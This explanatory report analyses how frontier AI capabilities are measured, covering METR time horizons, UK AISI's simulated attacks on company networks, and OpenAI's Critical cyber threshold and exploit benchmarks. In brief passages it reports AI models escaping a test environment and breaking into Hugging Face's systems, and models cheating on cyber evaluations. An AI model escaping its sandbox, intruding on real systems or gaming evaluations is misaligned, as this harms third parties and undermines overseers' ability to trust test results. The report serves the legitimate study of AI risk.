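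Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. The Institute said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or the start of a new trend. Two models released close together are not enough to tell. Later models would move further and further above the old trend line if progress had sped up, but would follow a line parallel to it after a one-off jump.

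The revised estimate is similar to METR's for software, which Help Net Security gives as a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two sets of tasks overlap in subject and the same few models determine both trends.

### When models solve the longest tasks

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly 100% of attempts at the longest tasks in the Institute's set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The Institute expects that without the limit, success rates would be so high that it could no longer calculate time horizons reliably.

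The reason is that the logistic formula needs failures as well as successes. If a model solves every task, any increase in h makes its successes more probable, so the best fit is an infinitely long horizon. Fitting software usually avoids this by penalising extreme values, which is called regularisation. The result then depends heavily on the size of the penalty. This is probably why the regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March affected recent models most.

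The estimate becomes unreliable well before a model solves every task. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. If all five took exactly 16 hours and the slope were again 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve 2.5 of them on average, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would solve 3.8. Quadrupling the horizon would therefore add only about 1.3 solved tasks, a difference that could easily be luck. On its page, METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks.

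Estimates of how long people take are also least certain for long tasks. The January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Adding long tasks still makes a model's time horizon less uncertain, even when the human times are estimates. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

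METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Still, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities most relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

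### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor used to measure how far published tests lag behind, needs no human timings. Epoch AI infers each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the benchmark scores. Harder benchmarks can extend the scale when models have nearly solved the old ones, provided some models have taken both. But a point on the index has no everyday meaning, whereas most people have some idea what five hours of programming involves.

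In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, above the earlier trend, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI's September analysis estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months.

GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days. But a high position on the index does not guarantee good work in an ordinary job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

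Such an index can also help distinguish a single jump from a faster trend. METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and used the company's version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This estimate draws on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. If so, outsiders who see only released models may recognise a faster trend months after the company does.

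### Are the tasks realistic?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too contrived for the chart to support predictions about automation. Software can mark all the answers, the agent never has to work with or against other agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR acknowledges these limitations. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

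METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to fields beyond software, including self-driving and computer use, sometimes with less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do in a law firm.

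Models still have weak judgement. In one task METR added in November, they had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's replies are persuasive about how fast models are improving at the kinds of work it has measured, but they do not show that models are equally capable at work that is hard to check.

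### How good are the human timings?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but considers human working time a flawed measure of their difficulty for a model. Models struggle with some things that people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and can quickly do others that would take people a very long time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) recognises this problem but takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

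The time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for models, though unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Advancing from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct, so the problem mainly affects how to interpret the progress of older models.

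The human timings are another source of error. METR uses only successful attempts, and Witkin objects that the people timed were a small and biased sample. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions. Counting failed human attempts made horizons 28–47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individuals would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but it could still be affected if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

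METR (2026) reports similar uncertainty in its March note on modelling choices, saying that the limited selection of tasks alone often makes time-horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. But it finds that correcting this would delay forecast dates by only about a year, because the error affects all models alike.

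### Have the testers done enough?

Poor elicitation can also make a horizon too short. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. It checks whether the token budget was sufficient and whether any successes came from cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. This is reasonable for comparing many models, but a company that spends months adapting one model to one kind of work might get a longer horizon from it.

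When METR moved to a different testing system, o3's time horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. On the larger task set, the differences almost disappeared. These small effects are reassuring, but both systems were METR's standard setups. The gaps between scaffolds with different tools or ways of working were much larger in the GAIA experiment.

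METR also cautions that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Its page gives no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, for example. A missing model could make a threshold crossing appear later than it was or hide a departure from the trend.

### Horizons inside a company

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in actual research than forecasts from METR's chart suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

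If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two groups, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March was 12 hours, roughly 14 times OpenAI's figure for that month. The models and tasks differed, but much of the gap could come from differences in the human times used. METR times people who are new to the code. In an experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know their own code, a task that METR would count as 12 hours might count as one hour in OpenAI's estimates.

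The growth rates are closer, since an increase from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months is a doubling every five months. But at 80% reliability, the same calculation gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which fits Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts implied. Two success rates per month are too few for a precise estimate, especially of a horizon so much shorter than the tasks tested. Still, OpenAI's agents may have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

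## The UK's simulated company networks: from rare success to every run

By the spring of 2026, the best models were solving nearly all of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) individual hacking tasks. An attack on a company takes dozens of such tasks in a row, across many computers, and one failure can end it. AISI therefore also tests models in *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent receives a goal and must carry out the whole attack. In April 2026, one model sometimes finished a fairly easy range. By December, AISI had reported that two models finished a much harder one in every completed run.

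AISI began building its own ranges because capture-the-flag exercises were becoming too easy for it to learn much from them. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes the exercises as unrealistic, not very complex, and poor at representing the monitoring of a defended network.

### Three networks

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The builders planted a route through the network, and nobody defends the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

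Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A later version of the model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

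Zero Energy, the hardest range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network with separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on the machines. The agent's goal was to gain administrator control of the research area. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. This time AISI planted no attack route, so the agent could only use one that the range's builders had overlooked.

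AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved the range.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy.

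### What ten runs can show

With only ten runs, the share that succeed may be far from the model's true success rate. An exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If x of n independent runs succeed, the lower limit is the rate at which x or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would happen that rarely.

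The formulas are simple when all the runs end the same way. If none succeeds, the upper limit is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

and if all succeed, the lower limit is

0.025^(1/n)

These limits are a little wider than the one for the App Store experiment, which put the whole 5% on one side.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
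| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

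Two intervals can overlap even when one model really is better, so it helps to compare the runs directly. If Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos Preview were equally good, the three successes would have fallen at random among their twenty runs. The chance that all three fall to Mythos is then

C(10, 3) / C(20, 3) = 120 / 1,140 = 10.5%

That is too high to rule out luck. But AISI also gave GPT-5.4 ten runs with the same token limit and four other models five runs each, and none of them finished either. Together with Opus 4.6's ten runs, that makes 40 failures, which lowers the chance to 0.6%. This comparison favours Mythos a little, because some of the older models were weaker than Opus 4.6. If only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are compared with Mythos, the chance is 3%. So it is fairly safe to say that Mythos Preview crossed a capability threshold in April.

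The improvement from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is much less certain. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, the later one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower suggests that it was better, but a second set of ten runs on The Last Ones could easily have shown no difference between them.

On Zero Energy, the gap between Sol and the Astra models is too large to be luck. Even if Sol had failed only three times, the chance that every failure would be Sol's and none GPT-6.2 Astra's would be 1 in 455 if the two were equally reliable. Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so they can't be ranked by success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost are about 60% lower.

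All these intervals describe repeated attacks on one network. The 12 successes are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve Zero Energy again under the same conditions. But they are a sample of one for estimating how often it could break into well-protected networks in general, because all 12 could have relied on a single weakness that the builders overlooked.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

A long task can seem to go from impossible to easy very quickly, even if the model improves gradually. Suppose a model succeeds at each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the run. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is p^32. The average number of steps completed is p + p² + … + p^32, which equals

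p × (1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% still almost never completes every step. A further rise to 98% increases its completion rate from 3% to 52%. A test of ten runs would probably show no progress after the first improvement and a sudden jump after the second.

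The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning than the number of completed runs, which stayed at zero until April 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Someone following the average could have expected a first success soon, but could not have predicted the month.

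### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden jumps of this kind in much simpler tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many examples, including arithmetic with numbers of a few digits. Scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply beyond a certain size. This was worrying for safety because tests of small models might give no warning of what a larger one could do.

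Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored answers. An arithmetic answer usually counted as correct only if every digit was right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved much more smoothly.

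They also found that some small models that seemed unable to do arithmetic did slightly better than chance on a larger set of questions. Similarly, Opus 4.6's ten failures on The Last Ones don't rule out some ability, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had warned that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out that some abilities could appear suddenly. Partial credit is better for forecasting cyberattack capability because it rises early. But a company whose attacker stops at step 16 is much better off than one whose attacker reaches step 32, so the jump in completed attacks has real consequences even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

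Broader tests by the security company Irregular also suggest a smaller improvement than the jump on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of tasks. On one set, which uses real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%. These are large gains for one generation of models, but much smaller than a jump from no successes to all of them.

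### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, and AISI's results do not fit that assumption well. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step. At that rate, it should have got past step 22 of The Last Ones in about a third of its runs and finished in about 22%. But in AISI's tests of seven models released up to February 2026, no run got past step 22. Some of the later steps are probably much harder than the early ones.

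Mythos Preview's results fit a constant success rate per step better. Its average of 22 steps implies a 97.6% chance of completing each step and a 46% chance of finishing all 32, which is compatible with 3 successes in 10 runs. It completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three successful runs, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps.

Cooling Tower, which has only seven steps, is a clearer counterexample. A model that finishes The Last Ones 30% of the time needs a success rate of about 96% per step, and at that rate it would finish a seven-step range 77% of the time. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower at all in April. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to the relative difficulty of different ranges.

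Steps within a run are also linked, which makes complete successes more common than multiplying the average success rate would suggest. An agent that maps the network well early on will find many later steps easier, and one that misunderstands it may keep making related mistakes. Suppose half of the runs have a 99% success rate per step and the other half have 81%. Applying the average rate of 90% to all 32 steps would give a completion rate of 3%, but 36% of the runs would finish.

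AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives two possible reasons why a model stalls at a step. The model may lack the security skill for that step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. The step count alone doesn't show which is the cause, but testers could separate the two by starting a fresh run at the difficult step. If the model then gets through, the length of the task was probably the problem.

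### Bigger budgets, longer attacks

An agent that fails at a step can usually try something else, so its chances depend on how many tokens it has left. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget:

average steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

For Opus 4.6, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens added about six steps, so b is about 6. If this trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to match the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million. The trend may not hold at that scale, but it gives a rough idea of how far extra spending can make up for a weaker model. A run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a billion tokens would cost about $850, which an attacker with a valuable target could easily afford.

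Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that it would have done better with more. AISI has also found that raising token limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, partly because newer models can make better use of a large budget and a low limit hides this. The same problem affects the security time horizons that AISI measured with only 2.5 million tokens per task.

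A token limit could have changed the result on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so with a limit of 50 million it would have failed at least half of its runs instead of succeeding in all of them, unless it had worked differently. According to Thesis9, AISI accepts that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol's failures under the tested conditions therefore do not show that it could never solve the range.

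### How much of a surprise was Zero Energy?

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI also saw behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The models treated the network as an open research problem, formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools.

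However, the range was easier than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration "gave the models more access to internal systems at the start." The models had no login details, but they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world.

The configuration error makes the successes somewhat less surprising. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review of the design had found no complete route to the goal, and that AISI's checks missed the error. The review and the forecast both concerned the network as designed, but the models attacked a slightly different one, so it is hard to say how many of the 23 successes would have happened on a correctly configured network.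 AISI plans to fix the error and test two starting positions separately, one outside the network and one inside, which should settle the question.

The error matters much less for comparing the models. It was in the range's own router, so Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

Leaving out a planted route also makes successes harder to judge. In The Last Ones, testers know which path they meant the agent to take, so a success by any other path stands out. In Zero Energy every path is unplanned, so someone has to read the logs to decide whether an agent defeated the company's defences or exploited a flaw in the simulation. This check is especially important because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

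The lack of human defenders is a bigger limitation for judging the real danger. Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no security team watched for alarms or responded to them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for a good team to notice and cut off the attack, but the result cannot show whether a team would have noticed it.

Other conditions differed from those in a real company. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that a small network has fewer ways in, which makes an attack harder, but also less to search, which makes it easier. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.

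AISI nevertheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. This is right about what the models can do in that network from that starting point, because they have already done it, and a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could only make it easier. The results are not a floor for real attacks, in which the models would also have to get in from outside, get around OpenAI's safeguards and avoid the defenders. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to place both models in its highest category of cyber risk.

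The NCSC takes a similar view. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the agency's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports his view that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks by themselves. That judgement rests partly on the NCSC's knowledge that ordinary companies' security is often poor, and it does not assume the models can beat a well-run security team.

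### How long until anyone can download it?

OpenAI can monitor its customers, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw a model. None of this works once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can copy the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up.

AISI measured this delay with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put it at 4 to 7 months. For models released between January and September 2025, the delay had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on individual security tasks, which puts it 4 months behind. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost 7 months earlier.

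The longer delay on the range suggests that open models trail further behind on long attacks than on single tasks, though AISI considers the evidence from its ranges weaker because it has fewer of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not the best model of its day, so DeepSeek's delay on this test was more than 7 months. AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

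Haigh cites a delay of 4 to 6 months and expects open-weight models to match GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A delay of 4 to 7 months from Astra's release in mid-November would mean a date between mid-March and mid-June. With the older delay of up to 10 months, it could be as late as September. Both estimates depend on open developers matching the latest jump as quickly as they matched earlier progress. AISI warns that its measurements do not show that they can, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

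Mythos Preview first solved The Last Ones in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, one should solve it between August and November. If none had done so by the end of the year, that would suggest the April jump was harder to copy than earlier ones.

Open models can also be very cheap. At advertised prices, a run with 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus 4.6 run cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. If a model at that price had a 1% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, 71 attempts would give about a 51% chance of at least one success. A failed attempt in a simulation only uses up tokens, but one against a defended company might also set off an alarm.

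## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold: applying a definition written in words

OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra in Critical, its highest category of cyber risk, before the UK institute reported the model's success on Zero Energy. Critical is defined only in words, without the clear finish of a simulated network or the pass mark of a bar exam, so people at the company had to decide whether the test results met the definition. They first said they could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and 25 days later they declared that it had.

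### High and Critical

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. It reaches Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no real precedent. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, because an insider could misuse the model before its release or the model could do harm by itself.

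In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets (hardened systems have extra protection against attack). It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws) for them, at all levels of severity. The second is that it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish when given only a general goal.

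### Many, hardened, without human intervention

Protection is a matter of degree, and the definitions leave unclear how a hardened system differs from a reasonably hardened one. "Many" could refer to products or to installations. A flaw in one popular browser affects only one product but exposes a huge number of computers. "Critical systems" might mean power grids and banks, or any software that many other things depend on.

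"Without human intervention" also needs interpretation, because someone has to choose the target, supply the tools and start the agent. As in the App Store experiment, testers have to decide which kinds of help count. The definition gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether a model "can" write a working exploit if it succeeds once in fifty attempts.

OpenAI's public summary is looser than the definition. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That would still be true if a person guided some steps. The summary also leaves out the severity levels and the word "critical". The same announcement gives the full conditions, so the looser wording does not show that OpenAI applied a weaker test. But many readers will remember only the summary.

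Wording had already caused a dispute earlier in the year. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach High in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that safety experts accused the company of failing to add the required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown.

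The framework uses that phrase in its description of the risk, but the adjacent list of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, since the safeguards exist to address the risk, but the critics' reading follows the text more closely.

### Four weeks in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but because of the break-in OpenAI was already tightening its security when Astra's test results came in. It is therefore hard to tell which changes the threshold caused.

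| Date | What OpenAI announced | What changed inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules stopped; monitoring covered every use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | It has slowed the development of its models | The largest planned training run stayed on hold after a two-week pause in other training |
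| 1 September | Astra meets the threshold | The large run had restarted on 28 August; some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
| 3 September | Astra's release | A monitoring system like the internal one began to cover customers' use of Astra with tools |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the first step, which the company announced a day after reaching its conclusion. OpenAI isolated test environments, restricted network access and added protection for Astra's weights. Automated monitors began reading the model's written reasoning and could trigger a security response.

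The training pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes the new monitoring system. If the system detects a probable violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

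Most of the internal changes thus came before OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed the threshold. This follows the framework, under which the company should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross it. The formal declaration changed less, because the large training run had restarted four days earlier.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rest of the framework. For Critical models, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused a good deal of work but continued training on a smaller scale. It can argue that "cannot rule out" is not the same as reaching the threshold, and that it had written the requirements by the time it declared the threshold met. But the 2025 framework did not specify the Critical standard, so OpenAI had to write it while developing the model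 that would have to meet it.

OpenAI released Astra first to a limited group of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying customers. The general version reviews and repairs code but refuses more advanced security work, such as writing a program to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI reserved those abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the limits also block some legitimate defensive work.

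Refusals alone are not enough protection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 59%. OpenAI therefore also uses separate software to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

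### A perfect score on old flaws

ExploitBench is a public test of whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. All 41 of its tasks concern V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw, and the fix for it.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test divides progress into 16 stages and gives the model five attempts at each task. If the model reaches the final goal, running code of its choice, in any attempt, the task scores 100%. Otherwise, the score is the number of different stages the model reached, divided by 16. The overall result is the average task score.

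Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. A perfect score doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded. If a model has the same chance p of full success on every attempt, its chance of solving all 41 tasks within five attempts each is

[1 − (1 − p)^5]^41

For p = 56%, this is about 50%, so a model that fails almost half its attempts could quite easily get a perfect score. Astra's success rate is probably higher than 56%, because it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

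OpenAI had a more specific reason to distrust the result. In one task, Astra could not exploit the intended flaw but succeeded with a different published flaw that it had memorised. To reduce the effect of memorisation, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's launch page for the model gives scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol.

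| Test | What the model must do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newer flaws | 39.0% | 5.5%; 11.5% with fewer limits |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in varied software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browser engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how private programs function | 88.0% | 55.9% |
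| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in 22 targets, all but one of them zero-days | 45.5% | 4.5% |

Contamination probably explains part of Astra's 61-point drop, but the new test is also harder. It includes official Chrome releases, whereas the original uses V8 outside a full browser. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow full success. If five didn't, the highest possible score would be 75%, and Astra would have scored just over half of that.

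Differences in scoring may also matter. Astra's 39% is probably an average over repeated attempts, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8 and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full success, without partial credit. The original test takes the best of five attempts. A model with a 39% chance on every attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 92% of the time. The effect is smaller in practice because real flaws vary in difficulty, but best-of-five scoring could still account for much of the difference between the two results.

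Sol's score fell by at least 67 points, more than Astra's did, so contamination of Astra alone cannot explain the pattern. Either both models had benefited from old material or the new test was harder for both.

A good way to separate the two explanations would be to match the new flaws, by severity and target, with flaws published shortly before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and score both sets the same way. Any difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of contamination. The system card describes no such comparison.

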